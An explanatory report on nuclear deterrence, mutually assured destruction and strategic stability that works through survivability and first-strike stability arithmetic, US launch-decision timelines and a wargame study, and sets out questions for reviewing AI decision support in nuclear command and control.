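# Mutually Assured Destruction, Strategic Stability and Automated Nuclear Decision Support

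## How nuclear deterrence works and where computers enter the decision

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have relied on it against each other since the 1950s. The two main ideas in the theory are mutually assured destruction (MAD) and strategic stability. Under MAD, each side could still destroy the other as a society even after absorbing a first strike. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, is the absence of any incentive to strike first.

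Computers have been part of nuclear deterrence almost from the start. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe SAGE, an air-defence system of the late 1950s that ran on one of the first computer networks. The newer proposal is to let AI analyse warnings and suggest responses. Language models might do some of that work. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and propose actions in words.

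### Retaliation and what has to survive

The classic definition of assured destruction comes from McNamara (1967), the US defence secretary of the 1960s, who described it in *Mutual Deterrence* as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". The ability had to be real, and the other side had to believe in both the ability and the will to use it. McNamara counted more than 2,200 weapons in the American alert forces and estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. On those figures, the United States could have lost four-fifths of its alert weapons and still carried out the threat.

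Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, meaning the forces and communications that would survive a first strike and allow a country to retaliate. Communications are included because a submarine that never receives an order is no threat. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the requirements for deterrence are stringent and that two nuclear arsenals do not produce a stalemate by themselves. John Loosbrock, the editor who reprinted the essay in 1959, wrote that a country can rest its deterrent only on "what we would have left", not on what it has.

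A first-strike capability, in McNamara's usage, is the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. A state whose opponent has this capability lacks a secure second strike. An opponent would pursue it through counterforce, which means attacking nuclear forces and command rather than cities and industry.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, the strategist Donald Brennan added "mutual" to McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" in 1969 so that the acronym would ridicule the idea of two countries holding each other's populations hostage. Brennan accepted that technology and politics might make this condition inevitable for a time, but he objected to perpetuating it. His objection treats MAD as a policy that a government can choose to keep. The political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser held instead that MAD, once established, was "a fact,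 not a policy", as the blog essay *Variable MADness* reports. Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky similarly argued in *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s* that a MAD world prevailed whatever targeting schemes planners proposed.

Both usages are legitimate, but official planning never fitted the second one neatly. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* sets two aims for the strategic forces, assured destruction and "damage limiting", which meant using both offensive and defensive means to reduce the harm an enemy could do. A government can live in a condition of MAD while buying weapons and software meant to weaken that condition. A reviewer therefore learns very little from a vendor's assurance that a system is "consistent with MAD" until the vendor specifies which usage it means.

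Fear of retaliation is one reason states refrain from using nuclear weapons. Another is the nuclear taboo, a norm against using them even when doing so might bring a military advantage. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) mention that the taboo may help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War, since North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. The taboo depends on people who hold it, whereas a computer will give weight to the horror of nuclear use, or to the damage from retaliation, only if its designers or training data lead it to do so.

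### Stability in a crisis and over the years

Officials use the term "strategic stability" loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, sets out several meanings. In the narrow sense, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. More broadly, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and some speakers use it for harmonious relations in general. Acton found that the United States used the narrow sense fairly consistently and Russia much less so, while Chinese writers disputed whether the concept applied to their country's relations with Washington at all. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) traces the first joint US-Soviet use of the term to an agreed 1990 statement, which tied it closely to the technical question of whether a first strike would benefit the attacker.

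The narrow sense of strategic stability is the useful one for judging software, because one can ask whether a program gives somebody a reason to strike first, while nobody can test whether it promotes peace.

Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns whether a crisis gives either side a reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how this can happen in 1960. Suppose that striking first would destroy many of the opponent's weapons. Each side then has some reason to go first, and each knows that the other does too. Fear of attack becomes a reason to attack, even if neither government wants war. Schelling claimed that this could turn a bad crisis into a catastrophe, but he never claimed that it was the main way a nuclear war would start.

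Acton's definition covers such an incentive even if either side only perceives it, so a tracking system that does not work can still damage crisis stability if the opponent believes that it works.

During the Cold War, analysts put great effort into simulating nuclear exchanges to calculate whether it was better to strike or wait. Acton thinks the models had some value but left out whatever analysts could not quantify, including emotion, miscalculation, poor communication and bad advice. Leaving out bad advice is a problem for anyone evaluating decision support, because these systems supply advice. Decision support here means any system that assesses the situation, predicts the opponent or proposes options while a person keeps the authority to decide. Acton also doubts that a frightened state would usually attempt a disarming strike, and thinks it more likely to fire a few weapons to scare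 the other side into backing down.

Arms-race stability concerns whether either side gains by building more weapons. Acton traces arms-race instability to the same fear of a first strike that drives crisis instability, but over a longer period. A government worried about a first strike can raise its alert level within hours, move existing missiles within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and this seems to have contributed to the decision to send missiles to Cuba. A system that looks harmless in a crisis can still contribute to an arms race, for instance if better tracking of mobile missiles persuades the opponent to build more of them.

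### One decision, from warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects a state's leaders to its nuclear weapons through the sensors, communication links, people and procedures used to warn and order its nuclear forces. The American system has over 250 components, by Cortino and Murphy's count, and works under an "always/never" rule. A presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. These two requirements conflict, and automation that helps meet the first can easily make the second harder to meet.

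The US procedure serves as the example here because it is the best documented. Other countries place the authority to order nuclear use elsewhere. India and Pakistan, for instance, give it to bodies chaired by the prime minister.

A land-based intercontinental missile takes a little under thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may take only ten to fifteen.

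The first step is detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once, and ground radars can confirm a long-range missile in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Much of this step is already automatic, although human operators still interpret the data. When a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, the system generates an alert without waiting for a person (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). Proposals to use AI here mostly aim to make the data cleaner. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. It also discusses comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known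 missiles, and searching sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument.

The next step is attack assessment, which means judging whether the signals amount to an attack. Algorithms merge the raw feeds and calculate where and when each missile will land. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* leaves the judgement of whether North America is under attack to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. It also calls for two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared. Accounts differ on how firm that requirement is. Saltini and colleagues present it as a condition for any alert, while the Department describes it more mildly as a help to credibility. Knight-Boyle observes that a president under pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrive. Because the rule exists to guard against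 false alarms, a reviewer should find out which version a given system assumes. An obvious use of AI at this step is to combine data from many sensors and separate warheads from decoys. Agahi doubts, however, that AI systems will have the context to judge whether a launch makes sense politically.

Officers then convene an emergency conference, adding more senior people as confidence grows or time runs short, until the president joins. Software already tracks the readiness of the forces automatically and displays the threat on shared screens. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising NC3, including data processing and decision support, but that humans would make the final decisions. The conference is still a conversation between people, and it is fragile because any adviser may be unreachable and the president need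 not listen to those who are present.

The president alone then chooses among prepared options. A military aide carries a "black book" of strike plans, which planners simplified after President Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. The president can also decline to fire, or ask Strategic Command to devise a new option, which is called adaptive planning. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers must review it. Existing software lays out options and their consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to go further and continuously generate, evaluate and re-rank strike options as intelligence arrives. Faster planning would not speed up the legal review, and there would be a temptation to shorten it.

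Authentication and transmission are quick. The president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit", which only proves identity. Pre-programmed systems help turn the order into a message of about 150 characters, which the Pentagon's command centre can send within a minute. Proposals to use AI at this step concern routing messages through a damaged network and defending it against intrusion. The officers at the command centre know why the order has come and must refuse an illegal one. The launch crews don't know the reason for the order, so they have almost no basis for judging it. Five two-person crews share each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and any two crews can fire them by turning their keys.

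Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order. To launch them before they are destroyed by an attack with a thirty-minute flight time, the president must decide by about minute twenty-seven. If radar confirms the attack at minute ten, seventeen minutes remain for officers to assess it, reach the president and explain the options, and for the president to decide. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites estimate that the president would have fewer than ten of those minutes. If the attack is a submarine-launched missile with a twelve-minute flight time, all of this must be finished by about minute nine.

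These deadlines come mainly from the silos and apply to a leader who wants the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. American submarines need about fifteen minutes to prepare a launch, but those hidden at sea can wait out the first strike, and airborne command posts are meant to send them orders if the fixed centres are destroyed. A machine that saves two minutes therefore matters much more to a government relying on launch on warning than to one prepared to ride out an attack.

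It is hard to establish how much AI is already part of this chain. Saltini and colleagues judge it highly likely that integration is under way, citing OpenAI's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories among other evidence. That work is weak evidence, since trying out a model on laboratory research is very different from integrating it into a command centre. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, for example in cybersecurity. Most of the automation documented in public sources is of the older kind, which follows thresholds and procedures that people set in advance.

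### Informing, recommending and executing

Saltini and colleagues write that today's systems "process information, suggest options, and implement decisions". These are three distinct roles, and one product may fill more than one.

A machine informs when it reports what is happening, such as a missile track, the probability that the track is real, or the readiness of a submarine. It recommends when it proposes or ranks actions. It is easy to cross from one to the other without noticing. A screen that lists four responses and omits a fifth has given advice, even if its manual calls it information. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus and never see the more inventive choices. The black book is also a menu, but planners and lawyers prepare it in peacetime, so its contents can be debated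 before anyone needs them. There is hardly any time to debate a list that software produced ninety seconds ago.

Executing means carrying out a decision, and systems that do this differ mainly in whether a person has ordered the particular act. Software that formats an authenticated launch message executes a person's order, while a system that fires by itself once its sensors report nuclear explosions would act without one. The Soviet Perimeter system was an intermediate case, since it could pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker if contact with the leadership failed. Political promises, such as the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control, address the decision to use nuclear weapons. They barely cover informing and recommending, the roles in which current proposals would use AI.

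### Questions for a reviewer

Anyone who has to approve, reject or oversee such a system needs answers to these questions in order, because if the system fails an early one, the later ones may not matter.

1. With the system in place, could each side still retaliate after a first strike, and would each side believe it?
2. If a war began with a limited exchange, meaning nuclear use restricted in number, targets or area, would the system help to keep it limited or push it towards a full-scale one?
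3. Whose doctrine does the system contain, and in what form did its designers write it down?
4. How much confidence does a warning from it deserve, given how rarely real attacks occur?
5. Can it launch, or commit a government to launching, without a fresh human order?
6. If it includes a language model, how does that model behave in simulated crises?
7. Does the model give the same advice when the same situation reaches it in different words?
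8. Does the person in charge have the time, the information and the standing to overrule it?
9. Which of these requirements follow from deterrence doctrine, and which need some other justification?

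## Measuring whether each side could still retaliate

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense expressed assured destruction as a number because it had to decide how many weapons to buy. A computer can check whether an arsenal meets that number by subtracting what a first strike would destroy and comparing the remainder with what planners considered enough. The hard parts are deciding how much is enough and estimating the probabilities used in the subtraction.

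### How much destruction was enough

In *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, McNamara (1964) gave President Lyndon Johnson an early version of the standard. In the text published by the National Security Archive, McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. He then assumed that the loss of about a quarter of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough.

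By the end of the decade the standard had fallen to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* takes these figures from Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. They described the standard as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. Their office estimated that 100 delivered one-megaton warheads, or their equivalent, would kill 37 million people, 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 raised those shares only to 21 and 72 per cent, and beyond that the added damage shrank sharply relative to the cost.

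The standard therefore seems to have been based at least as much on the point where extra weapons stopped being worth their cost as on any evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. A hundred warheads were already enough to exceed the industrial target, but the population target required two hundred.

The published figures do not quite agree either. In the 1967 speech McNamara counted on four hundred delivered weapons, while the Systems Analysis Office calculated that a hundred one-megaton equivalents would destroy more than half of Soviet industry. The difference in units probably explains some of the gap, because many American warheads were smaller than a megaton. Anyone who finds an assured-destruction threshold written into a program should ask which unit it uses and who chose the level.

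### Counting the survivors

Counting only the weapons that would survive an attack can reverse a purchasing decision. For the 1968 budget, McNamara compared two missiles by their ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload. For the whole inventory, the cost was $4.5 million for the silo-based Minuteman II and $14.2 million for the submarine-based Polaris A-3. For the payload that would survive a heavy Soviet attack, it was $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris. The Polaris figure was the same for light and heavy attacks because he assumed that the Soviet Union could not find the submarines.

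For silos, the standard estimate is:

survivors = N(1 − p)^k

Here N is the number of silos, p is the probability that one attacking warhead destroys its target, and k is the number of warheads aimed at each silo. A silo survives only if every warhead aimed at it fails, so the probabilities of failure multiply.

Suppose a hypothetical country has 400 silos and an attacker aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a probability p = 0.8 of destroying its target, a silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, and on average 16 remain. One warhead per silo would leave 80, and three would leave about three. With two per silo, the attacker uses 800 warheads to destroy an average of 384 missiles. If each of those missiles carried a single warhead, that is a bad trade for the attacker, who uses more than two warheads for each one destroyed.

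The average of sixteen is fairly dependable if each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that no silo survives is then below one in ten million.

The assumption that warheads fail independently is questionable because the attacking warheads share a design, a guidance system and a set of target coordinates, and one fault in any of these could spoil the whole attack. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault so bad that every silo survives, the expected number of survivors rises from 16 to about 54. But the one-in-ten chance of facing 400 intact missiles matters more to the attacker than the average, and a program that reports only the average would omit it.

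No one knows p very well either. It depends on the missile's accuracy and reliability, the explosive yield and the strength of the silo, and no one has observed how these combine in a nuclear war.

### Adding submarines and missile defence

Suppose the same country now has ten missile submarines at sea with 80 warheads each. The table shows each stage of its retaliation if 95 per cent of the submarine warheads survive and if 50 per cent do. The other values are also invented: 80 per cent of surviving weapons work, the attacker's missile defence stops a quarter of the working weapons, and each warhead counts as half a megaton-equivalent.

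| Step | 95% of submarine warheads survive | 50% survive |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving silo warheads | 16 | 16 |
| Surviving submarine warheads | 760 | 400 |
| Total surviving | 776 | 416 |
| Still working | 621 | 333 |
| Past the missile defence | 466 | 250 |
| Megaton-equivalents delivered | 233 | 125 |

The late-1960s standard for retaliation was roughly 200 megaton-equivalents. This country meets it if its submarines stay well hidden, but not if it loses half of them. Even then, it could destroy more than half of an economy like the Soviet one, but it would miss the population target.

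The silos hardly affect the result. If the attacker's missiles improved from p = 0.8 to p = 0.9, four silos would survive instead of sixteen, a loss of twelve warheads out of 776. The change in submarine survival removes 360 warheads, so a reviewer with limited time should focus on the submarine estimate.

"Fifty per cent survival" can also mean two very different things. If each submarine independently has an even chance of escaping, about half the fleet survives, and the chance of losing all ten boats is about one in a thousand. If instead there is an even chance that the opponent has found a way to track every boat, the country keeps either all 800 warheads or none of them, and if it keeps none, it retaliates with 16 silo missiles. The average is 400 warheads in both cases. *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (Chrzanowski, 1991) discusses two risks of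 the second kind, a Soviet breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare and a technical fault across the whole fleet. Chrzanowski, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought neither very probable, but warned that after deep arms cuts the United States would have less redundancy to absorb such a surprise. A new AI tracking method would pose the same kind of risk, because a method that finds one submarine may well find the others.

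The table is also misleading in treating missile defence as a fixed percentage, because interceptors are limited in number. Suppose the attacker has enough to stop 100 warheads. That is about a tenth of the 960 working warheads in the country's full arsenal, but 30 per cent of the 333 left in the right-hand column. If the submarines were all gone, the interceptors could stop everything left in the silos. The same defence can therefore be much more effective against retaliation weakened by a first strike than against a first strike itself.

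This is why many analysts regard nationwide missile defence as destabilising. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that stability would generally erode if either superpower deployed such defences against the other's offensive forces. They allowed that a lower level of defence, enough to handle an accidental launch or an attack by a small third country, might not have this effect, but the American deployment proposed at the time seemed to them to exceed that level.

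Cost was a further objection. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, then an Air Force general, spent most of a year comparing every available means of limiting damage to the United States, from interceptors to fallout shelters. His main finding, reported in *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent 2008), was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and for less money. The Systems Analysis Office found that deaths in a nuclear exchange would be very high without missile defence, and also with defences covering 25 or 52 cities.

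### The first-strike stability index

A country can have enough weapons to retaliate and still do much better by firing first. Chrzanowski therefore distinguishes the sufficiency of retaliatory forces from first-strike stability, which is largely the same as crisis stability. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability by whether either superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first. The paper measures it by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and was struck. Kent and David Thaler turned this comparison into an index at RAND in 1989.

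The physicist Gregory Canavan, at Los Alamos, later wrote out a compact version for two equal opponents. In Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, everything depends on two quantities. F is the number of weapons that the side striking first lands on "value" targets, meaning anything the victim values apart from its missiles. S is the number that the victim lands on the attacker's value targets in return. With V for the number of value targets on each side, the costs are:

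C1 = [(1 − e^(−S/V)) + L·e^(−F/V)] / (1 + L)

C2 = [(1 − e^(−F/V)) + L·e^(−S/V)] / (1 + L)

index = C1 / C2

C1 is the cost of striking first. Its first term is the damage the attacker suffers from retaliation, which rises towards 1 as S grows. Its second term is the damage the attacker wanted to inflict but did not. C2 is the cost of striking second and has the same two terms with F and S exchanged. L is the weight a government gives to hurting the opponent compared with protecting itself. An index below 1 means that striking first has a lower cost than striking second, and the incentive to strike first grows as the index falls.

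This example reuses the invented country, now facing an identical opponent. The attacker has 1,200 warheads, uses 800 against silos and has 400 left for value targets. The table uses V = 1,000 and L = 0.5, and leaves out failures and missile defence. It also shows what happens if each silo missile carries three warheads instead of one.

| Warheads per silo missile | Submarine survival | F | S | C1 | C2 | Index |
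|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 400 | 776 | 0.583 | 0.373 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 400 | 416 | 0.450 | 0.440 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 95% | 1,200 | 808 | 0.470 | 0.614 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 50% | 1,200 | 448 | 0.341 | 0.679 | 0.50 |

With one warhead per missile, striking first is a disadvantage as long as the submarines are safe, because the attacker uses two warheads to destroy one. Losing half the submarines lowers the index to about 1. With three warheads per missile, two warheads destroy three, so the index falls below 1 even when the submarines are safe. Canavan's own runs also showed stability rising as missiles carry fewer warheads and as each warhead becomes less likely to destroy its target. Kent and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability by itself, and may even harm it, because the types of weapon and the way they are based matter more than the total.

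An index of 0.76 means only that being struck first would be worse than striking first, and should not be read as a forecast of war. In that row the attacker still loses about 55 per cent of its own value targets to retaliation, and a government that doubts whether the other side will strike at all can also choose to do nothing.

Canavan acknowledges that many of these choices are arbitrary. The formula adds damage to oneself and damage to the enemy, although Canavan calls the two incommensurate. One could multiply the costs instead. American analysts also used the difference C2 − C1, which generally gives similar results. But some Russian analysts, and analyses based on MAD, looked at C2 alone, and Canavan reports that this measure disagrees strongly with the other two. Two governments could therefore run calculations on identical arsenals and reach opposite conclusions about whether a new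 weapon was destabilising. A reviewer should ask for the result under each measure and which one the opponent's planners are likely to use.

### Fear, broken command links and a wargame

The definition of first-strike stability refers to what each side perceives, but the formula includes only weapons and targets. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) objected, much as Acton did, that exchange calculations leave out human factors, and added that these calculations exaggerate the importance of force posture. Chrzanowski argued that such models are mainly useful for showing the assumptions their conclusions depend on, including those about alert rates, prompt launch and the targets required for deterrence.

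The formula also assumes working command links, and without them S is zero. Chrzanowski saw a version of this danger in better sensors, data fusion and rapid retargeting, which would let a country do more with fewer weapons. If the retaliatory force came to depend on a few such assets, an opponent would have a new reason to strike first and would aim at them. The warning applies directly to AI decision support, so a system that makes retaliation much more effective should be at least as hard to destroy as the weapons it serves.

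In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study how leaders would behave if they thought that their command links were open to attack. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played it in 115 teams at the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, several universities and elsewhere, including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and declared that it now ruled it. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams had no live opponent. They chose from sixteen actions, wrote a plan and then answered individual surveys.

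The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups, varying only two facts. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had the same kind of attack against them. The third group learned both facts, and the fourth learned neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only the cyberattack used them, as did 11 per cent of the teams with both the cyberattack and the vulnerability. No other teams did. These percentages represent very few teams, perhaps five out of 24 and three out of 26, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

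The teams that were only vulnerable were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of losing the ability to retaliate makes people fire first. Close to half of their players said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use in that scenario. No team's plan gave fear for its own command system as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

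Having the cyberattack, however, made teams bolder. Over 80 per cent of the teams that had it used it in the second scenario. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear capability, 39 relied on the cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other means such as air strikes. About 30 per cent of the teams without the cyberattack wrote one into their plans anyway. The cards describing the cyberattack and the vulnerability used almost the same cautious wording, but players tended to trust the attack and play down the vulnerability.

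Vulnerability did have one dangerous effect, in that some teams responded by giving lower commanders the authority to launch or by proposing to automate retaliation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" to deter the neighbour.

These results call for caution because the researchers deliberately made the cyberattack stronger than a real one is likely to be, and no opponent reacted to what the teams did. In addition, 71 per cent of the players were American, and about one in six claimed nuclear expertise. Even so, the game contradicts half of the reasoning behind the index. The formula treats fear of being disarmed and the advantage of disarming the opponent as two sides of one incentive, but in the game only the advantage led anyone to attack. By analogy, a submarine-tracking system may be most worrying when the government using it feels confident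 in it, though the researchers did not test such a system.

### Whether mutual vulnerability is ending

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. *The New Era of Counterforce*, their 2017 article, examines the two main ways of protecting a weapon, hardening and hiding. Hardened silos worked well when attacking warheads were inaccurate, but modern guidance removes much of that protection, which raises p in the formula. Hiding was effective when nobody could watch large areas of land or sea continuously. Better sensors and faster data processing make it harder, which lowers the survival rate of mobile missiles and perhaps of submarines. AI-assisted tracking would make hiding harder still, since much of the difficulty of finding these weapons lies in sorting through the data.

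Critics have several replies. One is that a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the opponent's weapons. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker's tracking system locates each of them 90 per cent of the time. On average five escape, and the chance of catching all 50 is about 0.5 per cent. For an even chance of catching every launcher, the system would have to find each one with a probability of 98.6 per cent, and the attacker would have to keep every location up to date until a warhead arrived. A system that achieves the "90 per cent detection" its vendor claims may therefore still leave the opponent able to destroy several cities. This calculation again assumes that each launcher is found or missed independently, so it would not hold if a single flaw exposed them all at once.

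Another reply is that the side being tracked can adapt by moving its launchers more often, building decoys or feeding false data to the sensors. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception as much as detection. The training data for a tracking model come mostly from peacetime, when an opponent has good reason not to reveal its best deceptions.

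Part of the dispute is about how much retaliation is enough to deter. If five surviving launchers are enough, because no political goal is worth five cities, then mutual vulnerability is very hard to escape. If deterrence requires something like McNamara's 200 megaton-equivalents, a country can lose its deterrent much more easily, and one with a small arsenal may never have had one. Lieber and Press's argument is strongest for small arsenals, where a few improvements in tracking could allow an attacker to destroy most of the force. Against Russia, which has hundreds of warheads at sea and on mobile launchers, their argument requires several breakthroughs to work at the same time.

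Even if Lieber and Press are wrong about Russia, Russian leaders may believe something similar. According to the synopsis of a RAND study listed by Blackwell's, Russian leaders' fear of American prompt counterforce weapons has become a significant source of instability in recent years.

Arms control used to supply some of the numbers for these calculations. CSBA's *Rethinking Armageddon* notes that the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic nuclear weapons each. The treaty also provided for data exchanges and inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. This loss makes N, the simplest term in the exchange arithmetic, harder to determine. When an analyst has to estimate the number of warheads on each missile from satellite images, the result depends heavily on that estimate,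 because the index falls from 1.56 with one warhead per missile to 0.76 with three.

China's build-up adds a problem that a two-sided index cannot represent. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built at least 300 new missile silos. The United States would need at least 600 warheads to aim two at each silo, which is more than a third of the number New START allowed it to deploy.

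In the better case, the invented country could deliver 233 megaton-equivalents after a first strike, enough to deter one opponent by the old standard. If there were a third power and the country wanted to hold both opponents at risk, it would need about 400. It could buy more weapons, but each opponent would then see a force nearly twice as large as the one needed to deter it alone, and might build more too. Two powers might also attack together, or one might wait while the others exhausted themselves, and no ratio of C1 to C2 describes these possibilities.

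Some American strategists argue that the United States should seek nuclear superiority. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) replies that they confuse deterrence, which means preventing an attack, with compellence, which means forcing an opponent to make concessions. Advocates of superiority cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 as evidence that the larger arsenal brings political advantage. According to the paper, this way of thinking has distorted American force planning and arms control for decades. A software tool serves deterrence if it checks whether a side could still retaliate after an attack. If it instead scores its user on the margin over the opponent, it rewards the conditions that lower the stability index.

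Golden Dome has revived the old argument about missile defence. The Trump administration began the programme in 2025 to defend the United States against missile attack, including attack by Russia and China, partly with interceptors based in space. It is doubtful that it could stop a full Russian strike, for the reason Kent gave in the 1960s, unless interceptors have become much cheaper compared with warheads. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider the smaller retaliation they could mount after an American first strike, and a partial defence would be more effective against that. They can respond by adding warheads or by finding ways around the interceptors. They can also plan to launch on warning, which would get their missiles out of the silos before an attack arrived but would make them depend on the warning being correct.

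Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a nuclear-armed state's confidence in its second-strike forces largely determines how much risk it will take with AI. A state that expects to be disarmed has more reason to accept dangerous automation than one that trusts its submarines and so has little to gain from handing decisions to machines. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any direct evidence yet, because states have only begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems, though the wargame teams that turned to automation fit the argument. Horowitz also expects that people will at first think new technology works better than it does. The United States could therefore come to believe that its tracking system made a disarming strike possible, and its opponent could automate retaliation in response, before the system had reliably found a single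 submarine.

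## Judging whether a limited exchange could stay limited

MAD between two countries does not settle what happens if one of them fires a single nuclear weapon at a naval base, or ten at an invading army, and strategists disagree about what it implies. Some hold that any nuclear use could end in the destruction of both societies, so almost nothing could make it rational. Others think mutual vulnerability makes smaller attacks thinkable, because an opponent who has lost a base still has a strong reason to avoid losing its cities.

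Governments often rely on both views at once. During the Cold War, NATO wanted Moscow to believe that a small nuclear war would escalate, while its planners prepared limited nuclear options in the hope that such a war could be contained. A decision-support system cannot combine the two views this way. If it ranks a limited strike above conceding, its designers have made an assumption about how likely the war is to escalate, even if they never wrote it down.

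### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the best-known version of the argument in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, an all-out attack would be suicidal for either, so a threat to answer a border invasion with one is hard to believe. The side with the stronger army may then feel free to invade. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the strategic level produces instability below it. The reasoning extends to small nuclear strikes, because the victim's most destructive reply would still be suicidal.

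Snyder added that one could argue the opposite. When neither side feels pressure to launch a disarming strike, a defender could use a few nuclear weapons without immediately triggering a full-scale exchange. An aggressor who foresees this may decide not to invade.

The record of fighting between nuclear powers is short and fits both versions. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil and the two armies fought for about two months. Perry World House (2026) describes the conflict of May 2025, in which Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, as another rare case of such fighting. Nuclear arsenals did not prevent the fighting, but neither side used them or tried to conquer the other. The political scientist Robert Powell's formal model explains some of this restraint. Powell assumes that bringing more military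 power to a dispute raises the risk of nuclear war, and he finds that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side.

The stability-instability paradox holds that a stable strategic balance may tempt leaders to start a small war, but they may be wrong about how it will end. Software that treats a stable balance as grounds for limited strikes would repeat their mistake.

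### From a single war plan to limited options

The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), left almost no way to fight a small one. It called for one huge attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to the National Security Archive, it targeted cities and industry as well as military forces. White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) that the size of the attack depended mainly on how much warning the United States received. The alert force could deliver almost 1,500 weapons with one hour's warning, and the full force could deliver about 3,400 with 28 hours' warning. A Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, whereas the bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945 yielded about 20 kilotons. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108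 Million Soviets* (2011) reports estimates of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead.

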